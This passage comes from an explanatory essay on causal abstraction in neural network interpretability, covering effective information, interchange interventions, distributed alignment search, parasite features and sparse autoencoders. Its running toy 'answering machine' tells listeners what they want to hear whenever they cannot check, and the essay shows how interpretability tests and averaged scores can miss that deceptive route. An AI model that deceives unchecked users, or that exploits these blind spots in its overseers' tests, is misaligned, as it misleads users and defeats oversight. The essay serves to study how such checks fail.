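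The same manoeuvre can hide the answering machine's route. We can replace the listener's wish, w, with a variable a that is 1 if the wish agrees with the machine's finding, o, and 0 if it doesn't. The new triple (o, a, c) contains the same information as (o, w, c), since o and a together determine w. The output is o, reversed if a and c are both 0.

Suppose an experimenter changes only o to test whether the answer depends on the machine's finding. With the original variables, the output changes in the four states where the listener can check and stays the same in the other four. With the new variables, changing only o means keeping a fixed, so the wish changes too, and the output changes in all eight states. The machine then appears to report its finding every time, including in (1,1,0), where it only tells the listener what they want to hear.

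A more complete set of tests removes the disagreement. Changing *a* alone alters the output only when the listener can't check, so an experimenter who tries both kinds of change recovers the routes with either set of variables. But the choice of variables could mislead someone who runs a single test and treats the result as a measure of honesty.

Requiring interventions to have definite effects doesn't solve this problem. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. A requirement like this can rule out ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol. But for the answering machine, changing o with w fixed and changing o with a fixed both have definite effects on the output.

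Simplicity doesn't settle the choice either, because both descriptions have three binary variables and a short rule for the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and it is often unclear what counts as one thing. The problem also arises in practice. The paper reports that two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

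If the machine physically stores w in one place and o in another, an experimenter has a good reason to use them as the variables, because changing one doesn't change the other. A trained network has no such labelled places. Researchers usually assume that the variables correspond to directions in the space of activations, which limits the translations to linear ones. Geiger and colleagues note that this has worked for many tasks in language models, but that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences developed clearly non-linear representations. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and points out that the conclusions of many methods depend on the choice.

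### Effective information

*Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) examines how to measure proportionality. The best-known score for comparing levels is *effective information*. Hoel (2016) uses it in *When the map is better than the territory* to argue that a coarse model can be more informative about causes than a fully detailed one.

To calculate it, set the system to each of its n states equally often and see which state follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state provides about the next one:

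EI = (1/n) Σ D(next state after do(s) ‖ average next state), summed over the states s.

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A state contributes a lot if setting the system to it leads to an unusual next state. Effective information is highest when every state leads reliably to a different next state, and zero when all states have the same effect. A partition with one cell therefore scores zero, which excludes one of the two trivial abstractions.

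The simplest interesting case has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to one of those three at random, and state 4 always stays where it is. Setting the four states equally often makes all four equally likely to come next, so the next state has an uncertainty of 2 bits. Some of this is noise. After states 1 to 3, the next state is one of three equally likely possibilities, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, and after state 4 there is none. The average noise is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so

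EI = 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we merge states 1 to 3, there are two cells and each always leads to itself. Setting the model to each cell equally often gives a score of 1 bit. This is higher than the detailed model's score, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*. If instead seven states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the detailed score falls to about 0.54 bits, while the merged score is still 1 bit. The detailed score approaches zero as the number of randomly moving states grows.

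Hoel also defines *effectiveness*, which is effective information divided by log₂ n, the maximum for a system with n states. A switch that turns a light on or off and a dial that sets a light to one of 256 brightness levels both have an effectiveness of 1. But the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8, because the dial allows much finer control.

| Cells in the four-state example | Effective information (bits) | Effectiveness |
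|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separate | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 1 |

Merging states can raise the score even in a deterministic network. Hoel's example is a network of six AND gates, each of which turns on only if both its inputs were on. Many of the 64 states lead to the same next state, so the detailed model scores 2.43 bits out of a possible 6. The best coarse model has eight states, each leading to a different next state, and scores 3 bits.

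### Where the extra information comes from

The two scores in the four-state example come from different experiments. The detailed experiment puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time. The coarse one does so half the time, because state 4 is one of its two cells, and puts the system in each of the other three states a sixth of the time. If we use the coarse experiment's proportions but keep track of all four states, the next state has an uncertainty of about 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 is noise, so the detailed model also provides exactly 1 bit.

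If the interventions and their proportions stay the same, merging states cannot increase the information that the interventions provide about what follows, because the coarse result can be worked out from the detailed one. Any apparent gain comes entirely from changing those proportions.

Hoel interprets this by comparing a causal system to a noisy communication channel, and a coarse model to a code that gets messages through it reliably. In the four-state example, interventions can transmit at most 1 bit, and setting the two cells equally often achieves this. This makes effective information a reasonable guide to which differences someone can use to control the system, but it doesn't show that the coarse level contains causes missing from the detailed one.

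Critics have raised both points. Aaronson's *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* sceptically describes the theory as claiming the "amazing discovery" that scientific reductionism is false. Joe Dewhurst argues that effective information supports emergence only in an epistemic sense, which concerns what we can learn from describing a system at different levels. Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object that the even spread of interventions has no basis in the system, and that averaging over merged states produces macro-variables whose interventions are ambiguous.

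A small change to the four-state example shows why the ambiguity matters. Suppose state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to one of the first three states at random, while states 1 and 2 still never lead directly to state 4. If we merge states 1 to 3, Hoel's method sets the merged cell by choosing one of the three at random, so the chance of moving to state 4 is 0.1. The detailed score is now 0.69 bits and the merged score is 0.76, so the merger still looks like an improvement. But if state 4 is dangerous, the coarse model assigns a 10% risk to all three states, when the true risk is 30% for state 3 and zero for states 1 and 2.

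The merged model is weakly lumpable, so a test that starts the system with equal chances of being in states 1, 2 and 3 won't reveal the problem.

### Hoel's revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and rebuilds the theory on two more basic ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause c is *sufficient* for an effect e to the extent that e follows when c is present, measured by P(e | c). It is *necessary* to the extent that e would not have occurred without c, measured by 1 − P(e | not c), where "not c" covers the other possible causes in the system.

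A coarse cause can seem better than a detailed one because it can be necessary for the effect as well as sufficient. The exact positions and velocities of the molecules in a room are sufficient for a thermostat to read 20°C, but they aren't necessary, because countless other arrangements would give the same reading. The room's temperature is both sufficient and necessary. This is close to Yablo's point about the pigeon, since being scarlet was sufficient for Sophie to peck but not necessary.

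Under the revised theory, one moves from the full detail to a coarse model by merging a few states at a time, and records how much the causal score rises at each step, rather than looking for a single best level. In one version, this score equals the old effectiveness. In the original four-state example, merging states 1 and 2 raises it by 0.17, and adding state 3 raises it by another 0.42. Hoel calls a system more complex if the gains are spread over many levels.

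The revision still sets all the states at each level equally often. Hoel defends this by arguing that a causal analysis should consider what could happen as well as what usually does. If a component always copies its own value and has always been at 1, the observed data can't show what would happen if it were at 0. This is a good reason to include unusual states, but it doesn't explain why every state should have the same weight, or why the weights should change when we merge some of the states. The revision also discards coarse models whose behaviour over time doesn't match that of the detailed system. Whether this excludes a merger like the one with the hidden 30% risk depends on the starting states used for the comparison.

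### Scoring the answering machine

Effective information normally concerns a system's next state, but we can also apply it to an output. Half of the answering machine's eight states give 0 and half give 1, with no noise, so if an experimenter sets the eight states equally often, the state provides 1 bit about the output. Setting the two output cells equally often also provides 1 bit, so effective information doesn't distinguish the full description from one that hides the route.

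Dividing by the logarithm of the number of states breaks the tie in favour of hiding the difference between (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The eight states score 1/3, because log₂ 8 is 3, and the two output cells score 1. Since (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) lead to the same output, keeping them separate only lowers the score.

We can also compute effective information from the machine's own next step. On the second turn described earlier, c becomes 1 and the other two variables stay the same. The eight states lead to four different next states, so effective information is 2 bits and effectiveness is 2/3. Merging every pair of states that differ only in c keeps the 2 bits and raises effectiveness to 1, both the highest possible scores. But the merger discards the variable that determines the route, and it puts (0,1,0), where the first answer is false, in the same cell as (0,1,1), where it is true.

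A modeller who cares about the route could include it in the effect, so that the experiment records both the output and the route that produced it. Effective information is then 2 bits for the eight states and for the four cells that keep output and route, but only 1 bit for the two output cells. The merger that hides the route now lowers effective information, but it still doesn't lower the normalised score, which is 1 for both the four cells and the two.

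## Testing a coarse model by intervening on the network

A coarse model built from a chosen effect and set of variables may not describe how a particular network works. One way to check is to change part of the network's state and see whether the output changes as the model predicts. *Causal abstraction* is the theory behind such tests. A coarse model can predict every output correctly and still fail one. It can also pass for bad reasons, and researchers have recently found several ways this can happen.

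### From neurons to coarse variables

In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined *constructive abstraction*, in which each variable of the coarse model summarises a separate group of detailed variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this definition to neural networks. An alignment between the network and the coarse model sorts the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each coarse variable and another for neurons that the coarse model ignores. For each coarse variable, the alignment also includes a function that converts its group's activations into a value of that variable. Together, these functions form a map τ from states of the network to settings of the coarse model.

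Write Nᵢ(x) for the state that results from running the network on input x with intervention i, and H for the coarse model. Then H is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i that sets whole groups of neurons to values τ can convert. Here τ(i) is the coarse model's counterpart of i, so the equation is the earlier requirement that intervening and abstracting give the same result in either order.

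Every such alignment combines three operations: ignoring variables, joining several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate them with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three neurons,

Y₁ = R(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = R(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = R(x₁ + x₂),

where R replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). We can ignore Y₃ by letting the output depend directly on x₁ + x₂. We can then join Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, and merge the pair's values into a single bit B, which is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The coarse model outputs x₁ if B = 1 and x₂ if B = 0, which is right for every input.

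The paper presents the result of each step as a constructive abstraction, but the last merger fails if we intervene on the pair. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and we set the pair to (5, 0), its values when the inputs are 9 and 4. This sets B to 1, so the coarse model outputs x₁, which is 1, but the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 3) = 4. The network's output depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which B leaves out. Setting B to 1 therefore has no single effect, just like setting total cholesterol to medium.

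### Swapping parts of a state

The values (5, 0) came from running the same network on another input, which is how an *interchange intervention* works. The experimenter runs the network on a *source* input and records the activations of one group of neurons, then runs it on a *base* input with the recorded values in place of that group's own. The experimenter makes the corresponding swap in the coarse model and compares the two models' outputs. *Interchange accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so interchange accuracy on such pairs is ordinary accuracy.

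The answering machine shows how this differs from a test of behaviour. It outputs its finding o if the listener can check (c = 1) and the listener's wish w if not. Suppose that every listener in the test wants the true answer, so that w = o. Only four states occur: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The coarse model "output = o" predicts the output correctly in all four, so its behavioural accuracy is 100%.

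We now swap o between inputs, across the 16 pairs of base and source. In eight pairs, o is the same in both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the prediction is correct. In the other eight, the swap makes w and o differ, which they don't in any of the original inputs. The listener in the base can check in four of these pairs, and there the output changes with o as predicted. In the remaining four, the listener can't check and the output doesn't change, so the prediction is wrong. The coarse model is right for 12 of the 16 swaps, which gives it an interchange accuracy of 75%, or 50% if we count only the swaps that change o.

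The swaps reveal the machine's second route even though no listener in the test wanted a false answer. The models "output = o" and "output = w" both score 75%, so that score doesn't show that the machine mostly reports its own finding. The score also depends on the inputs. "Output = o" scores 99.5% if 99 listeners in 100 can check, and 100% if all of them can.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

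An experimenter can swap o in the answering machine because o has its own place in the state. In a trained network, one neuron often contributes to several variables and one variable is spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the network should output "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons are

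H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose we think H₁ stands for x₁ and H₂ for x₂. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap in H₁ from the source. The coarse model now has both inputs equal to 1 and outputs "true". In the network, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, for a sum of only 1.54, so the output is "false". The alignment is wrong because each neuron mixes both inputs. Yet this is the only one of the 16 pairs for which swapping H₁ gives the wrong output, so the mistaken alignment has an interchange accuracy of 94%.

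The two numbers are x₁ and x₂ rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly, and swapping these coordinates gives the right output every time. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such rotations automatically:

1. Choose a coarse model, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each coarse variable will get.
2. Pick a base and a source, make the swap in the coarse model, and record its output as the target.
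3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and multiply both states by a rotation matrix. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Compare the output with the target and adjust the rotation matrix slightly to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the interchange accuracy.

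Geiger and colleagues tried this on a network trained to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, the task of the two circuits in the previous section. The coarse model works like the first of those circuits, which checks each pair separately. With 16 neurons per layer, the search found a rotation of the first layer with 100% interchange accuracy, while the best alignment with individual neurons reached 73%. Another coarse model, which stores the identity of the first object, scored between 49% and 55% in every layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

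Another test checked whether the network had kept the first two objects or only the relation between them. If it had merely stored the objects, the part of its state that represented "the first pair matches" should have contained a smaller part that represented the first object. The search found no such part, scoring about 51%, which suggests that the network kept the relation and dropped the objects.

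The result was different for BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The coarse variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Its alignment also scored 100%, but they could split the aligned part into representations of the two words with 97% to 98% accuracy. A network can therefore score perfectly even if it merges much less than the coarse model does. The researchers measured all these scores on the data they used to fit the rotations.

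### Models that agree only on a limited range of inputs

A search for the highest score can also select the wrong variable. If the answering machine receives only inputs for which w = o, and o and w are plotted as the two coordinates of a plane, the only points that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping along the o axis scores 75%. Swapping along the diagonal, which measures o + w, replaces both the finding and the wish, so the output always matches the source's finding and the score is 100%. Distributed alignment search would therefore select the diagonal, and a researcher who labelled it "the machine's finding" would conclude that the output depends on the finding alone.

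The table compares the machine with two simpler ones that have the same three variables. Each figure is the rate at which "output = o" is correct on inputs with w = o.

| Machine | No swap | Swapping o | Swapping along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs its finding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs its finding only if the listener can check | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Always outputs the listener's wish | 100% | 50% | 100% |

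If models are equivalent only on a limited range of inputs, it is unclear in what sense they follow different rules. The three machines behave identically as long as w = o. Swapping o makes them behave differently, but only by creating states that never occur in that range. One could argue that what a machine would do in a state it never enters is irrelevant.

The reply is unconvincing for this machine, because a listener who wants a false answer would put the machine in such a state, and the swap shows in advance what it will do then. The reply has more force for a large network, where a swap may create a state that no input could produce, and the network's response to that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* only partly addresses this problem. In an alignment built from interchange interventions, the functions apply only to values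 that some input produces, but two such values can still form a combination that no input produces.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. There is some evidence that networks store information in ways that no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under five assumptions:

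- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs lead to different states in every layer;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some state that produces it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the steps of the algorithm;
- the network already gives the right outputs for the task.

If each input produces a different state, a complicated enough map can treat the state as a label for the input. After a swap, the combined labels identify both the base and source inputs. The inverse map can then send each combination to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The resulting match therefore doesn't show how the network computes its answers. Since the theorem already assumes that the outputs are right, an interchange test with unrestricted maps adds nothing to a test of behaviour.

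Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be found in practice. Their main language task was the choice of name mentioned earlier. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and their maps were small neural networks.

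With these maps, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100% at every size, though they could not do the task. The two smallest models still could not do it after full training, and the researchers could align the algorithm with them too, though less accurately. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex maps aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps did so only once the model was fully trained.

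The random models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment covers a case that the proof doesn't. Swapping part of a state for itself doesn't change the output, so including such swaps in the test would have revealed the random models' mistakes. An interchange score should at least be reported with the network's ordinary accuracy.

A further experiment used networks that the researchers had trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each say whether two inputs match. This is logically the same as "B and (A or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the formula a network had been trained to follow scored almost perfectly. The other formula scored about 75% on the network trained on the first formula and about 65% on the network trained on the second. With non-linear maps,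 both formulas scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the scores no longer showed which formula a network had been trained to follow.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, non-linear maps may find variables that it doesn't use, and there is no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

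### An inert neuron that seems to control grammar

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps have a similar fault. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes. Yet a linear map can make gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

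Suppose the network's state consists of two numbers, g and n, where g encodes the subject's gender but has no effect on the verb, and n makes the verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. The state (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman", with n negative in both because both subjects are singular. We can also describe the state by g and n − g, which loses no information because the change is an invertible linear map.

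If "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, swapping g while keeping n − g fixed sets g to 1. Since n − g is 0 for "the man", n also becomes 1, and the verb turns plural. In the other direction, n − g is −2 for "the woman", so setting g to −1 makes n equal to −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. This is the same change of variables as describing X and Y by X and Y − X in the previous section, but here a search could arrive at it without anyone intending it.

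Sutter and colleagues call g a *discriminative direction*, because it separates the inputs, and n a *steering direction*, because moving along it changes the output. A *parasite feature* is a variable that an alignment map creates by joining two such directions that the network doesn't connect.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated well enough. Suppose that along the discriminative direction, states in the two classes lie more than d from zero on opposite sides, and states in the same class differ by at most s. Along the steering direction, states lie at most m from zero, the output is settled beyond a threshold t on either side, and every state is at least e away from a threshold. The condition is

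e/s > (m + t)/(2d).

A swap between classes covers a distance of more than 2d along the discriminative direction, and a swap within a class covers at most s. The map multiplies this distance by k to give the movement along the steering direction. For the output to change whenever the classes differ, 2dk must be at least m + t, and for it to stay the same otherwise, sk must be less than e. Some value of k meets both requirements if the condition holds.

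The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption, that the network's ordinary outputs already agree with the false algorithm. The gender example violates this assumption because the model correctly writes "the woman is", so checking the outputs without any swap would refute the gender rule. That check wouldn't rule out a parasite whose algorithm gives the right answers.

Rotations are more limited because they can't amplify a difference. In the example with g and n, the best rotation moves n by half the difference in g, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the same swap would move n to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove in a second theorem that rotations can also create parasite features, but under stricter conditions.

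### Parasites in grammar and addition

To look for parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the state, then applies a linear map to just two of the coordinates.

The first experiment tried to make the subject's gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. The map was fitted on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. Swaps made with it clearly changed the verb, and had a stronger effect than swaps made with rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with the more flexible map multiplied the odds of the intended kind of verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, an ordinary rotation did just as well, with figures of about 12 for the flexible map and 13 for the rotation. Swapping the subject's grammatical number in Pythia-1b, which should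 change the verb, multiplied the odds by about 74.

This parasite is harmless because no researcher would believe that gender controls the verb. Carrying a digit when adding numbers is a more realistic case. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens, which gives 91. Results on a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, might contain a variable for whether to carry. Replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from a sum such as 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one.

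The researchers then looked for a map of the same kind that would make the carry change the answer by some other amount. For every number from 1 to 9, they found one that did so with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible way of adding has a carry that changes the answer by 7. If the search can find that variable as easily as the right one, finding the right one is poor evidence that the network uses it.

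Deleting the two coordinates that the map had found reduced the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. If the model had depended on the first two coordinates to determine when to carry, it would probably have made many more errors, since 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits require a carry. But models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiment with other numbers is stronger evidence. Neither experiment shows that the model has no carry variable, because the variable could be somewhere else or in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

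Plotting the two coordinates gave another sign of parasitism. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other diagonal. For the subject's actual number in Pythia-1b, the same kind of plot showed that singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

### The dispute over directions the network ignores

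Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a closely related *interpretability illusion* in 2024. It arises from a swap along a direction that combines two others. One separates the inputs but lies in the *null space*, the directions in a state that don't affect the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but normally doesn't vary. The two sentences about the man and the woman fit this description, because the output ignores g, and n is −1 in both. Makelov and colleagues argued that such a swap is unfaithful to the network because it uses the null space.

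Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie partly in the null space. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both papers. Suppose a network sets two neurons, u and v, to −1 for a singular subject and to 1 for a plural one, and later layers read only v. The difference between singular and plural lies along the diagonal of u and v, and half of it is in the null space. Swapping along the diagonal is still a fair way to swap what the network has stored.

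Wu and colleagues seem right that using the null space is not in itself a fault. The two cases differ in whether the part that later layers read already varies with the feature. In the network with u and v, swapping v alone has the same effect on the output as swapping along the diagonal. In the gender example, swapping n alone does nothing, because n has the same value for the man and the woman. A researcher who knows which directions the later layers read can check this directly, but in a deep network those directions are often unknown.

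Sutter and colleagues say the fault is joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not one of them is in the null space. This covers more cases, but they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two conditions, each of which they think is generally sufficient: either the two features have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect where the output changes along the other. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but carrying and adding ten don't, so the case against the carry variable depends on the experiments.

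### How far the remedies go

Geiger, Harding and Icard used two circuits to show why the permitted maps need limits, but they still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. They suggest approaching such questions through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a map that works only for the inputs used to fit it is little better than a list of memorised answers. The theorem about unrestricted maps is also not very damaging to causal abstraction on this view, because it proves only that a map exists.

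In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues fitted maps between an algorithm and a network on sentences with one set of names, then tested them on sentences with another. With the new names, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with a model whose weights were random. For the fully trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that could do the task from the one that couldn't.

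New inputs are less effective at exposing parasites. In another test from *Parasite Features*, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge whether short reviews were positive or negative. Sutter and colleagues fitted a map that made the topic of the review control the judgement. They fitted it on words such as "movie" and "dinner" and tested it on new words such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by 37 on average. The map had picked up a real difference between food and entertainment, so it worked on new examples of each, even though a review's topic has no bearing on whether the review is positive.

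The same applies to the answering machine. The diagonal direction passes the test on any number of new questions if every listener wants the true answer. It fails when a listener wants a false one, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same value of o + w, so the direction doesn't distinguish a finding of "no" from one of "yes". New inputs help if they break the coincidence the map relies on, and the tester has to think of that coincidence first.

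Restricting the maps also helps, up to a point. Linear maps could distinguish the two logical formulas when non-linear ones couldn't, which is good evidence for using them. But a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to produce the parasites in the addition task, and ordinary rotations were enough to produce the one in the grammar task in GPT2-medium. Tighter limits also increase the risk of missing a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues sensibly recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the features are linear, but the researcher has to supply that reason.

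Another remedy is to try the same kind of map on claims known to be false. The experiment with carries of 1 to 9 did this, and it exposed the problem more clearly than any test of the original claim. Geiger and colleagues had already run a similar check in 2023 by applying distributed alignment search to untrained networks. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore impressive only if the same search, using as many neurons, fails on an untrained network and on the wrong algorithm. Even then, a false claim that the researcher didn't think to test might have passed.

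These checks would be most useful for a claim such as "the answer depends on what the network has found out, whatever the listener wants". For the answering machine, the decisive case is a listener who wants a false answer and can't check it. If the data contain no such listener, a researcher can create the state by swapping o without w, but must already know which part of the network is o and which is w.

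## What average accuracy and reconstruction scores miss

Even if a test includes a listener who wants a false answer and can't check it, the result may be hard to see because researchers usually average a coarse model's scores over many inputs. These scores may measure accuracy or reconstruction, which is how closely someone can rebuild the network's state from the simplified description. Either average can be close to perfect for a coarse model that fails in every dangerous case.

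### One question in ten thousand

Suppose the listener can check the answers to all but one in 10,000 questions, and wants the wrong answer to those they can't check. On those questions, the machine outputs the listener's wish w instead of its finding o, so its answer is false. The coarse model "output = o" is 99.99% accurate, but it is wrong every time the machine gives a false answer. At a million questions a day, it would miss all 100 false answers.

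Testing more questions raises the chance of finding a false answer only slowly. A random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 questions. A single false answer in the larger sample would lower the coarse model's score from 100% to 99.997%.

Suppose another coarse model includes both routes but, because of an unrelated flaw, mispredicts one ordinary question in 1,000. It predicts every false answer, but it ranks lower on accuracy because it makes about ten times as many mistakes as "output = o". The ranking reverses if failing to predict a false answer counts as more than ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Reporting accuracy separately for listeners who can't check would also show which model is safer. But both remedies require someone to know beforehand which cases matter. Interchange accuracy has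 the same problem because it is an average over pairs of inputs.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

An average can mislead because of rare cases or because the inputs change after the test. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the second problem, compared simplified versions of small transformers with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

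The study's first transformers learned to match brackets. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the test was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening one. This requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open, which the network does using *attention*. Each position in the sequence has two lists of numbers, a key and a query, and receives information from the positions whose keys best match its query.

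Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries in a network's second layer from 32 dimensions to the four that captured most of their variation. On bracket patterns from the training data, filled with different types of bracket, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

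Another simplification had the opposite fault and would have made the network look more reliable than it was. It replaced the network's attention, which can be spread over several positions, with attention to only the best-matching one. The simplified version agreed with the original except on sequences nested more than ten deep, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version was slightly better.

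The researchers found that the first failure probably happened because the reduced keys and queries blurred the exact nesting depth. The reduced versions kept whether a position is odd or even, which the original keys and queries represent strongly. This is useful for matching because an opening bracket and its partner are always an odd number of places apart. Blurring the depth had mattered little on familiar patterns, but with eight dimensions the simplified network had trouble at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

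The results were similar for larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The researchers trained them on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the original less often in the new languages than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same piece of code, where agreement fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in one of the new languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

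Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting a simplification to more varied data would close some of these gaps. Others might remain, because a network can represent an important feature weakly, and methods that keep the largest variations tend to drop such features. The researchers studied small networks and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

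### Sparse autoencoders

Reducing dimensions has a further drawback for language models, which probably represent more features than they have dimensions. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network can do this by storing features as overlapping directions, as long as only a few are active at once. Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to try to recover these directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted code, and a sparse autoencoder allows only a few parts of that code to be active at a time.

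The autoencoder approximates a state h by

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary and fᵢ is how active that direction is. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active directions),

where the first term is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction, and λ sets how strongly to penalise active directions. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. Two states with the same values of f fall in the same cell, and the autoencoder can't tell them apart.

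The discarded part can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million directions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions reduced performance by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on data for one task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text.

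Little is known about what the reconstruction error contains, but it isn't just noise. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study that predicted much of the error's size and direction from the original state with a linear formula, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some of the structure in the states. What they miss also depends on the training data. Autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good direction for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat data did.

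Adding directions to the dictionary reduces the error, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, each data point gets its own direction, much like the useless abstraction that gives every state its own cell.

### Detecting harmful intent

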